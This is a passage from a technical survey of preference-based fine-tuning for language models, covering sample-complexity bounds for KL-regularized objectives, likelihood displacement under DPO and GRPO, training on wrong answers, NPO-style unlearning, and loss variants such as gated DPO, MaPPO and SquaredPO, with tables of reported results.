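In both stages, the number of comparisons needed also includes the usual exponential factor, here e^B, where B is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 2.7 when B = 1 and about 22,000 when B = 10. Zhao, Ye and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every method needs at least on the order of 1/(βε) or 1/ε² comparisons, whichever is smaller.

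### Covering only the best policy

With a fixed dataset, pessimism can replace the second stage. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, lower the estimated rewards so that, with high probability, none exceeds its true value. Choosing the policy that maximises J for these lowered rewards requires only on the order of 1/(βε) samples, multiplied by a coefficient for how well the data cover the best policy.

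Pessimism helps because overrating a response does far more damage than underrating it. Suppose the best policy gives a response 1% of the time, and the estimated reward for that response is wrong by 0.5 at β = 0.1.

| Error in the estimate | Probability under the learned policy | Shortfall in J |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 too high | 60% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 too low | 0.007% | 0.001 |

Overrating a response makes it more likely, which gives its error more weight in the average. An underrated response becomes very unlikely, so its error adds little. If every error is an underestimate, the average squared error is never larger under the "mid" policy than under the best policy. The shortfall is then at most (1/β)·E_opt[(r̂ − r)²], which depends only on responses that the best policy gives.

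Zhao, Ji and colleagues assume numerical ratings in their main analysis, but they extend it to Bradley–Terry comparisons with a coverage coefficient adapted to pairs. They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples must grow in proportion to the best policy's coverage coefficient. In simulations with two responses, the shortfall fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, as predicted.

A different penalty can remove the coverage coefficient. For penalties with enough curvature everywhere, such as the χ² divergence, there is a proof of a 1/(βε) rate that requires neither pessimism nor any coverage condition. The proof also covers the χPO penalty, which adds χ² to KL. The rate doesn't guarantee a high true reward, because performance is now measured with the stricter penalty included, so even the best policy by that measure must stay close to the reference model.

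KL with its arguments swapped, KL(π_ref‖π), behaves more like ordinary KL. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, prove a 1/ε rate for it, again using pessimism and coverage of the best policy. If the penalty is weak, the rate goes back to 1/ε².

### The price of leaving out pessimism

Pessimism is hard to apply to a language model because it requires a reliable estimate of uncertainty for every response. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* shows that the 1/ε rate holds without pessimism. "Greedy" means treating the estimated reward as exact and using the policy that is optimal for it, as ordinary RLHF does.

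The proof relies on the limit from the previous section, which is exp(1/β) for rewards between 0 and 1. No optimal policy can make a response more likely than the reference model does by more than this factor, or less likely by more than the same factor. Data from the reference model therefore cover every candidate to some extent. The guarantee requires

n ≥ (6/β)·exp(2/β + 1)·C·log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons, where N is the number of reward functions the learner can choose from and δ is the chance of failure. Here C measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference model, and is 1 if the data follow that model exactly.

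For N = 2, δ = 0.05, C = 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to:

- about 4,400 comparisons at β = 1
- about 66,000 at β = 0.5
- about 3 trillion at β = 0.1.

The exponential factor may overstate the difficulty of typical problems. The paper's simulations used six responses and collected fresh comparisons at β = 1. Greedy sampling learned almost as fast as methods that deliberately explore uncertain responses, but the theorem requires the fewest comparisons at this value of β.

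Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, tested a much wider range of β, from 2 down to 0.0005, on a small problem with three prompts and three responses. The learner again collected feedback as it went, this time as numerical rewards. Greedy sampling did better than deliberate exploration under strong and moderate penalties, because the policy stayed random enough to try every response. Under weak penalties, greedy sampling could get stuck on poor responses, and deliberate exploration did better. Their new bounds for greedy sampling still contain a factor of exp(2/β).

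The exponential factor comes from greedy sampling, not from the goal itself. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) shows that a learner that explores deliberately among K responses has a total shortfall over T rounds of order K·log²T/β, and that no method can do better than order K·log T/β. With fixed data, pessimism replaces the exponential factor with the best policy's actual coverage coefficient, which can be as large as exp(1/β) but is often far smaller.

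*Greedy Sampling* also proves a 1/ε rate for preferences that no reward can describe, with an even larger exponential factor. This is compatible with the result by Huang and colleagues that covering a minimax winner is not enough, because in their setting an opponent can win with responses that are missing from the data. In *Greedy Sampling*, the KL penalty also applies to the opponent, so it can't rely on responses that the reference model never produces.

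### How low the number can go

For a simple case, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* gives upper and lower bounds on the amount of data needed that match apart from logarithmic factors. There are S prompts with A possible responses each, and the learner estimates the reward of each response to each prompt separately. The data are n numerical ratings of responses from the reference model, and the true rewards are between 0 and 1. C is the largest ratio of the best policy's probability for a response to the reference model's, whereas earlier sections mostly used an average.

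The method averages the ratings for each response, subtracts an amount proportional to 1/√(number of ratings), and outputs the optimal policy for these lowered rewards. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall in J is the smaller of

S·A·C/(βn) and √(S·A·C/n).

The two are equal when β = √(S·A·C/n). If S·A·C = 50 and n = 5,000, this happens at β = 0.1. With four times as many ratings, it happens at β = 0.05.

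| β | Shortfall with 5,000 ratings | Shortfall with 20,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

At β = 0.5, four times the data cut the shortfall to a quarter, but at β = 0.01 they only halve it. (The lower bound for strong penalties requires β below about 0.36, so it doesn't cover the first row.)

These numbers show how the shortfall scales and do not predict its size. With 25 combinations of prompt and response and a 5% chance of failure, the method subtracts 0.53, more than half the range of possible rewards, from the average rating of a response with 100 ratings.

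The number of responses matters here because the best policy gives some probability to all of them. In the hardest cases with a strong penalty, many responses are slightly better or slightly worse than average, and each misjudged response adds a little to the shortfall. Even with a very weak penalty, the best policy spreads its probability over all the responses that tie for best. If 10 of 30 equally likely responses tie, C is 3, compared with 30 for a policy that always gives the same one.

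The table holds C fixed, but C can grow as β shrinks, because the best policy moves further from the reference model. In the three-response example from the first section, C rises from 3.4 at β = 1 to 9.5 at β = 0.25. The only general limit on C is exp(1/β), so lowering β can require many more comparisons than the table shows.

With comparisons instead of ratings, factors such as e^B would come on top.

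Liu finds the same switch for a learner that can request feedback on any action, which removes the coverage problem. For K actions and a single step, the number of samples needed is of order

K/(ε·max{ε, β}),

so the faster rate applies when ε is below β. The general result also covers tasks with many steps. In simulations of one such task, Liu varied the number of samples per action from 100 to 30 million. The shortfall fell in proportion to 1/√n at first and to 1/n later, and it stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted curve.

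### Back to true reward

A policy that is nearly optimal under J can still be some way from the best true reward. Suppose π̂ comes within ε of the best possible J, and let π_c be any competitor. The KL divergence is never negative, so V(π̂) is at least J(π̂), which in turn is at least J(π_c) − ε. Writing out J(π_c) gives

V(π_c) − V(π̂) ≤ ε + β·KL(π_c‖π_ref).

If the competitor always gives a response with a reference probability of 1%, its KL is 4.6. To keep the total loss below 0.02, we could allow 0.01 for each term, which requires β to be about 0.002. But β is then smaller than ε, so the number of comparisons is again of order 1/ε², or 10,000. Liu makes the same point for multi-step tasks.

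The second term is a loss in true reward that remains even when the learner knows the reward exactly. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1.28β. The exact optimum for J then gives the worse response 22% of the time and loses 0.28β in true reward on average. Guaranteeing accuracy ε in true reward for every problem therefore requires β to be of order ε.

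This also explains how a fast rate can exist even though Huang and colleagues proved that the KL penalty is too weak. In their four-response example, the learner may confuse the two rare responses, which each have a reference probability of 1/(2n), and overrate the bad one. The table gives the resulting shortfall in J. The pessimistic learner scores each response by the lower of its two candidate rewards, so both rare responses get zero.

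| Comparisons | β = 0.1, no pessimism | β = 0.1, pessimism | β = 0.05, no pessimism | β = 0.05, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.014 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.0015 | 0.69 | 0.058 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.00015 | 0.18 | 0.010 |

At β = 0.1, the shortfall without pessimism eventually falls in proportion to 1/n, the fast rate, but only once n is well above exp(1/(2β)), which is about 150 at β = 0.1 and 22,000 at β = 0.05. Lowering β to get closer to the best true reward therefore raises the number of comparisons needed exponentially. This exponential growth is the reason for the slow 1/log n rate that Huang and colleagues proved for DPO.

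With pessimism, almost all of the remaining shortfall comes from missing the good rare response, which the data contain no information about. The policy gives the safe response more than 99% of the time at both values of β.

Neither kind of guarantee applies directly to DPO. The bounds that require good coverage of only the best policy rely on explicit pessimism, which DPO lacks. The greedy bound doesn't need pessimism, but it requires learned rewards to stay within a fixed range, and DPO's implicit rewards are unbounded.

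## Is it safer to push down responses the model has just produced?

Pushing down responses the model has just produced is usually safer. A model rarely samples responses it finds very unlikely, so training on fresh samples seldom pushes those down, and squeezing has less chance to build up. Fresh samples also reveal bad responses that have gained probability during training, so a judge can mark them down. But fresh wrong answers often share most of their text with right ones, so pushing them down can make the right ones less likely too. If the judge is poor, fresh data can also do more harm than a fixed dataset.

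### Why freshness should help

In the earlier softmax example, D had a probability of 0.01, and pushing it down moved probability from B and C to A. A fixed dataset can push D down in every epoch. A model that trains on its own latest samples (on-policy data) produces D once in 100 samples, and about once in 500 after one such push. A response as likely as A would appear in most batches, but pushing A down raises the probability of all the others.

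Fresh samples also cover responses that the original comparisons missed. In the first section's example of over-optimisation, the probability of a bad response absent from the data rose from 0.2 to 0.5. That response would make up about half of the fresh samples, so a judge would be very unlikely to miss it. The two-stage method of Zhao, Ye and colleagues applies the same idea by collecting its second batch of comparisons from an improved policy.

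However, sampled responses become less representative of the model's output as training changes the model. In the refusal experiment, the models generated both responses just before training, and DPO still made them comply more often. On-policy training also usually scores new responses with a reward model trained on the original comparisons, so the scores may be wrong.

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested when fresh samples and pushing responses down help. One task rewarded the shortest possible answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, and another rewarded answers close to the dataset's average length, which it wrote often. They varied freshness by changing how many responses the model wrote before training moved on to a new batch.

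With fresher samples, the model learned faster and better on the short-answer task, but freshness made little difference on the average-length task. Pushing responses down followed the same pattern, as DPO did much better than plain imitation only when the best answers were initially unlikely. On the short-answer task, DPO on fresh pairs did better than offline DPO or on-policy reinforcement learning.

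They also found a possible drawback of using a model's own responses. DPO lowered the likelihood of the preferred responses on AlpacaFarm, where the starting model had written both responses in each pair, but raised it on UltraFeedback, where other models had written them. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the greater differences between UltraFeedback's paired responses, which fits Razin and colleagues' account of displacement. But the models also differed in size, with 1.4 billion parameters for AlpacaFarm and 7 billion for UltraFeedback.

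### Fresh responses or better labels?

Iterative DPO is a common way to use fresh samples. Developers first fit a separate preference model to the original comparisons. The language model then writes several responses to each new prompt, the preference model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains on that pair. After a while, the process repeats with the updated model.

Iterative DPO usually beats offline DPO, even when both start from the same comparisons. This is somewhat surprising, because a preference model can't add information that its training data lack. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that much of the advantage comes from the preference model, because it extracts the information in the comparisons better than DPO's implicit rewards do.

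In their controlled experiments, a gold reward model labelled pairs of responses from Anthropic-HH. The separate preference model and the DPO model started from the same Pythia checkpoint and were trained on the same data. The preference model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward model and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses. When the researchers flipped labels at random, DPO's implicit reward model could memorise all the flipped labels, but the separate model could not.

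They then kept the original responses but replaced part of each hard label with the preference model's estimated probability. If the estimate is 70%, for example, training no longer pushes the two responses apart as though the preferred one would always win. The table gives the 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rates, averaged over comparisons with the starting model's responses and with the preferred responses in the data.

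| | Original labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Offline DPO with estimated probabilities | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

Better labels alone closed half the gap between offline DPO with the original labels and iterative DPO. Fresh responses may account for the rest, but choosing the best and worst of several candidates also produces clearer contrasts than the original pairs, which could explain some of it.

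The benefit of training on responses the model has just produced depends on how reliable the preference model is. When 45% of labels were flipped, iterative DPO got worse with every round, from 19.3% to 12.8% to 11.3%. Each round trains on the responses that the preference model rates highest and lowest, so a bad preference model does more damage than wrong labels do in a fixed dataset.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* estimates rewards directly from about 90,000 user reactions, without a learned judge. Its models answer requests such as "make it warmer" with two numbers between −6 and 6, which set a loudspeaker's filters. The table shows how often the models used the required format.

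| β | DPO, 0.5 billion parameters | DPO, 1.5 billion | GRPO, 0.5 billion | GRPO, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 98% | 10% | 94% | 100% |

GRPO was clearly more reliable, but the DPO results are hard to interpret. The DPO loss is constant at β = 0 and has no gradient, so it can't have caused the failures at that setting. The larger model also did much worse at β = 1 than at 0.5, although a stronger constraint should have limited drift. GRPO also penalised malformed answers directly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using fresh responses. Results from a task with two-number answers may also have little bearing on ordinary text.

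### When wrong answers share steps with right ones

Judging can be more reliable in mathematics and programming, because a program can often check the answer. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a popular reinforcement learning method for such tasks. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes the probability of each of its tokens up or down.

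In GRPO, if two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are right, each right answer has +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so wrong answers are pushed down hardest on problems that the model mostly solves. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong has no effect. GRPO also uses clipping to limit how far each update can move the policy. The original version includes a KL penalty, but developers of reasoning models often make it very small or drop it.

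Displacement can still occur when responses are freshly sampled from the model. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe *lazy likelihood displacement*, in which right answers become less likely or only slightly more likely. For each problem, they had a model write eight answers, made a single GRPO update, and measured the change in the log-likelihood of the right answers. They reset the model before the next problem.

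In DeepSeek-1.5B, right answers became less likely on a significant share of problems. In two Qwen models, many right answers became only slightly more likely. Training without pushing down wrong answers often made the increase several times larger, though on some problems it made the increase smaller.

Gains were smallest when the wrong answers were nearly right. One problem is to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong answer in the group lists the primes correctly and explains the right method, but leaves out 29 at the end and gives 8 instead of 9. GRPO pushes all of this answer's tokens down equally, including the correct steps it shares with right answers.

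Deng and colleagues therefore extend Razin and colleagues' hidden-embedding analysis to individual tokens. For each token in a wrong answer, their score, NTHR (negative token hidden reward), estimates how much pushing it down would also lower the probability of the right answers in the group. The score is high when the token's hidden embedding and prediction error are similar to those of tokens in the right answers. They then push high-scoring tokens down less during training. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

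| | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

The gains are consistent but not very secure. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they come from two small tests, on which NTHR solved six more problems in total. Its average on the other three tests fell by about a point.

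Not pushing down wrong answers at all lowered the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 41.1% to 39.8%, even though it often made the sampled right answers much more likely. Accuracy depends on all the ways to answer correctly, not only the sampled answers that training had just pushed up. Near misses may also be especially useful, since *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that they provide a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers. This favours weakening the push on the steps they share with right answers over discarding them.

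### Training only on wrong answers

Wrong answers can even be enough on their own. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, using only its right answers in one run and only its wrong answers in another. They measured how often at least one of k attempts was correct. (AIME 2025 is a set of 30 competition problems.)

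| | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

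Training on wrong answers alone nearly matched GRPO on a single attempt and preserved the model's ability to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, while training on right answers alone reduced that ability. The differences on AIME with 256 attempts are only a few problems, but the MATH results show the same pattern.

Zhu and colleagues argue that this happens because pushing down a sampled token shifts probability towards alternatives the model already favoured. The same arithmetic causes squeezing, but it does less harm here because the sampled wrong token is usually fairly likely, and a model already good at mathematics has plausible alternatives. Tokens that are almost certain, such as those required by grammar, barely move, because the push is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability.

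This explanation is incomplete, because training on right answers alone and training on wrong answers alone have the same objective on average. The probabilities of a right answer and a wrong answer add up to one, so lowering the second raises the first by the same amount. With unlimited samples and very small steps, both kinds of training would produce the same model. The difference must come from finite samples and larger steps.

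Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, each with probability 0.5, and the model never makes a mistake. Training on right answers pushes up whichever solution the model samples. In the softmax model, one step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. Both solutions were equally likely to be sampled, so the average over many runs stays even, but each run tends to drift towards one solution. Training on wrong answers has no effect here because there are none. This fits the finding that training on right answers quickly made the model's predictions more concentrated, while training on wrong answers left them about as varied as before.

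By the same calculation, when GRPO uses large groups, the share of the average push towards correctness that comes from wrong answers equals the model's success rate. On a problem the model solves 75% of the time, wrong answers supply 75% of that push.

Zhu and colleagues say that training on wrong answers refines what a model already knows. The clearest example is their second model, Qwen3-4B. Training on wrong answers alone raised its MATH accuracy with reasoning mode off to 94.0%, almost the 94.5% it had already reached with that mode on.

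### Unlearning, the pure case of pushing down

In *machine unlearning*, developers try to make a model forget particular training examples, such as private information, without retraining it from scratch. They have examples to push down but often no preferred response to push up. The simplest method, gradient ascent, minimises log π(y|x) on those examples. This amounts to training on wrong answers, but with a fixed dataset.

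Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent soon ruins the model. They used a model already trained on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors. At first, the model became more like one that had never seen the biographies it was meant to forget. Its performance on other questions then dropped to zero, and its answers became gibberish.

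The cause is a push that, as in the softmax example, doesn't fade as an example becomes unlikely. *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) instead uses the DPO loss without the preferred response:

L_NPO = (2/β)·log(1 + (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^β).

NPO multiplies the gradient used in gradient ascent by 2σ(β·log-ratio). This weight is 1 at the start and falls towards zero as the example becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 for longer and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

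Suppose that each step of gradient ascent lowers an example's log-probability by 1. With the weight included and β = 0.1, the total falls are approximately:

| Steps | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 76 |

The fall under NPO never stops completely, but it grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple classifier, in which NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. In their experiments, they combined NPO with training on the examples the model should remember. The model could then forget half of the TOFU authors with reasonable results, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

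NPO's weight also has an advantage over DPO's fading factor. If the preferred and dispreferred responses both lose 50 in log-probability, the margin stays at zero and DPO keeps pushing at its starting strength. At β = 0.1, NPO's push on the dispreferred response would drop to about 1% of its starting strength.

### Fresh failures and incomplete checks

Unlike a fixed set of examples, fresh samples change as the model changes. After training pushes down one kind of failure, the model may start producing another, which training then has to push down too. If every sampled answer fails, the sample doesn't show which answers should become more likely instead.

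*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) adapts NPO to this setting. It considers checks that can prove an answer wrong but not right. For example, a program that fails a test is faulty, but one that passes may still contain errors. On TACO, a set of programming problems, 64.5% of the programs that passed the public tests before training were wrong, and GRPO would push all of them up.

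Their method, NOPO, never pushes up an answer that passes. It applies the NPO loss to failed answers and multiplies it by the share of the group that passed. If 4 of 16 answers pass, NOPO pushes the other 12 down at a quarter of full strength, and if none pass, it doesn't push at all. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B solved CodeContests programming problems. The weighted method, from the study by Zhu, Xia and colleagues, gives right answers a tenth of the usual weight.

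| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Weighted method | 22.4% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

NOPO solved many more problems when it had many attempts, but its single-attempt score hardly improved and was far below GRPO's. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, its single-attempt score was slightly below the untrained model's. The figures for many attempts count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but a user who has only the incomplete tests may not be able to tell which attempt is right.

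Xu and colleagues found that weighting by the share of passing answers worked better than applying NPO directly, which supports their concern about groups in which every answer fails. Pushing down responses is most dangerous when valid outputs are very rare, because most of the probability taken from one invalid output then goes to other invalid outputs. Yang (2026), in *ANCORA*, cites Kimina-Prover, a 72-billion-parameter model for formal proofs. It had a "format collapse" early in GRPO training, and its developers responded by randomly discarding some negative samples.

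## Which changes to training limit the damage?

Short training at a low learning rate prevents much of the damage, provided the developer chooses the final checkpoint by the text it generates and not by its held-out loss. Changing the loss can also help. The developer can add a term that maintains the preferred response's probability, weaken the push on the dispreferred one, replace the KL penalty, or control the pair's combined probability. Most of these changes keep preferred responses from becoming much less likely, but it is less clear how often they produce a better model than well-tuned DPO.

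### Holding up the preferred response

The supervised term that stopped displacement in the refusal experiment, −λ·log π(y+|x), raises the upward push on log π(y+|x) to β·σ(−β·m) + λ and leaves the downward push on log π(y−|x) at β·σ(−β·m). Cho and colleagues point out that λ stays constant. At the common settings of β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the upward push starts out 21 times as strong as the downward one. As the margin m grows, β·σ(−β·m) shrinks and training becomes plain imitation of the preferred responses. Cho and colleagues also plotted the loss for one pair with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. With λ at 0.01 or 0.1, it looked much like the DPO loss. At λ = 1 it clearly favoured raising the preferred response's probability, and at λ = 10 the supervised term dominated the preference comparison.

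These values of λ apply to the total log-probability of a response. Averaging it over the tokens of a 200-token response makes the supervised term 200 times smaller, so at λ = 1 its initial push is a tenth of DPO's. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) also reports that a length-averaged term tends to raise the probability of short responses more than that of long ones.

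DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, steps in only when the preferred response falls below its reference probability. Write ℓ+ and ℓ− for the log-ratios of the two responses, so that m = ℓ+ − ℓ−. The loss is

−log σ(β·[m − λ·max(0, −ℓ+)]).

While ℓ+ is positive, DPO-Positive is the same as DPO. Once ℓ+ is negative, training pushes the preferred response up 1 + λ times as hard as it pushes the dispreferred one down. Suppose that ℓ+ = −10, ℓ− = −30 and λ = 5. The margin is 20, but the penalty of 50 reduces the bracket to −30. At β = 0.1, the fading factor then rises from 0.12 to 0.95, so training pushes strongly to restore the preferred response. But lowering ℓ− by another 50 would also cancel the penalty. Cho and colleagues therefore argue that DPO-Positive keeps DPO's basic flaw, because the loss still approaches its minimum whenever the dispreferred response's probability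 approaches zero.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* tested both methods on UltraFeedback. The chat score is the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and the figure in brackets is the average change on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% (−2.8) | 21.7% (−3.3) | 9.0% (−1.6) |
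| DPO with supervised term | 20.1% (+3.9) | 4.1% (+0.5) | 2.7% (−4.9) |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% (+0.8) | 15.9% (+1.4) | 4.4% (+1.3) |

DPO-Positive slightly improved the other abilities of all three models but did not raise their chat scores. Training with the supervised term gave worse chat results than DPO every time. Llama trained this way ranked only 38% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 75% after DPO.

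The quality of the preferred responses may explain why the supervised term worked so much better in the refusal experiment. The model had written the responses in that experiment itself, whereas UltraFeedback's come from other models, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may already write better answers than many of them. A supervised term teaches the model to imitate the preferred response, including its faults, while a comparison only teaches the model that the preferred response is better than the dispreferred one.

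### Weakening the downward push

If squeezing comes from pushing down responses that are already unlikely, training could simply push those responses less. Mouiche and Bahi do this with a weight g, which they call a gate:

L = −log σ(β·[ℓ+ − g·ℓ−]), where g = σ(50·(s − 0.1)).

s is the geometric mean of the dispreferred response's token probabilities under the current model. If s is 0.2, g is 0.99 and the loss is almost exactly DPO's. At s = 0.1 the downward push has half its usual weight, and at s = 0.05 it has 8%. The gate also makes the upward push last longer, because the fall in the dispreferred response's probability counts for less in the fading factor. A second version sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, so a few very unlikely tokens are enough to weaken the downward push.

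The table shows average changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH.

| | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO after imitating both responses | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Gated DPO, geometric mean | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gated DPO, 10th percentile | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

Gating gives a much smaller margin than DPO, but the model has not necessarily learned less. A margin of 8.5 already means that the probability of the preferred response has risen about 5,000-fold relative to the dispreferred one. With the geometric-mean gate, dispreferred responses became about 1,500 times less likely, which is enough to remove them from the output in most cases. DPO made them less likely by a factor of more than 10¹¹, a further reduction that no user would notice, and also suppressed preferred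 and unrelated responses. A small margin does not guarantee that training avoided this damage, however. Four of the five rows have margins between 8.5 and 8.9, yet the change in the preferred responses ranges from −12.2 to +1.3.

With the default thresholds, gated DPO raised preferred responses in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The benefit is smaller where ordinary DPO does less damage, as in LLaMA-7B on Anthropic-HH, where it lowered preferred responses by only 0.06. But the threshold can fail to prevent damage when it is changed. Mouiche and Bahi trained models to imitate both preferred and dispreferred responses before applying gated DPO with the threshold lowered to 0.03. On Pythia-410M, the gate then hardly acted, and preferred responses fell by 5.4.

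The evidence that gating improves output is weak. The gated models won all 32 comparisons judged by GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, with win rates of 52% to 69%, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO limits the push on the dispreferred response by replacing π(y−|x) in the loss with a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. With equal weights, training gains almost nothing from making the dispreferred response much less likely than half its reference probability, so any further improvement must come from the preferred response. Once the dispreferred response is 100 times less likely than at the start, the mixture cuts the push on it to 1%. They prove that, for a single pair whose loss falls at every step, the preferred response keeps at least half its reference probability. But a 200-token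 response becomes 100 times less likely when each token's probability falls by about 2%, so the method may stop using dispreferred responses early.

Both methods use only probabilities, whereas *MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses information about quality. Its loss has the same form as the gated one, but it weights ℓ− by the difference between the two responses' rewards, which a separate reward model scores on a scale with a range of 1. Training is therefore close to ordinary DPO when one response is far better, and mainly raises the preferred response's probability when the two are almost equally good.

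One of their examples asks how long a printer takes to print 200 pages. Both answers are correct, with rewards of 0.95 and 0.91, so the downward push has only 4% of its usual weight. The log-probabilities were:

| | Before training | DPO | MaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −14.3 | −121.5 | −10.4 |
| Dispreferred answer | −43.4 | −443.2 | −321.1 |
| Difference | 29.1 | 321.7 | 310.7 |

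MaPPO separated the answers almost as widely as DPO, but it did not make the preferred one less likely. The dispreferred answer's log-probability still fell by 278 despite its tiny weight, presumably because the model was also trained on other pairs.

MaPPO also improved chat scores. These are length-adjusted results on AlpacaEval 2:

| | Before training | DPO | MaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 15.4% | 18.2% | 30.6% |
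| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10.9% | 22.5% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.0% | 32.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 35.3% | 46.3% | 51.7% |

MaPPO needs a reward model, and any error in the model's scores changes how hard training pushes down the dispreferred response. In these experiments, the reward model chose the best and worst of eight responses for each pair. DPO then discarded the scores, while MaPPO kept using them, so some of the gain may come from the extra information and not from preventing displacement. The gain was also smaller in some settings. On AlpacaEval 2, it was 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and about 1 point when Lan and colleagues added the same weight to IPO on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

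### Changing the divergence

χPO changes the penalty to stop rare responses from rising too far. Pipano and colleagues change it to stop responses in the data from falling. They consider penalties of the form Σ π_ref·f(π/π_ref), where KL has f(t) = t·log t, and identify two conditions. The slope of f must go to minus infinity as t approaches zero, or the derivation of a DPO-style loss fails. To resist displacement, f must also have its minimum at t = 1 or above. KL has its minimum at 1/e, the source of the displacement in their lemma.

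Their choice, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which has its minimum at 1. With z for a response's probability relative to the reference model, the loss is

−log σ(β·[φ(z+) − φ(z−)]), where φ(z) = (log z)/z.

In DPO, φ(z) is log z. SquaredPO divides this by z, which makes a fall in probability count for far more. If β is 0.01 and only the dispreferred response's probability changes, its log-probability must fall by 460 under DPO before the fading factor reaches 0.01, but by only 4.6 under SquaredPO.

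They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs at this β. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those of the model before training:

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

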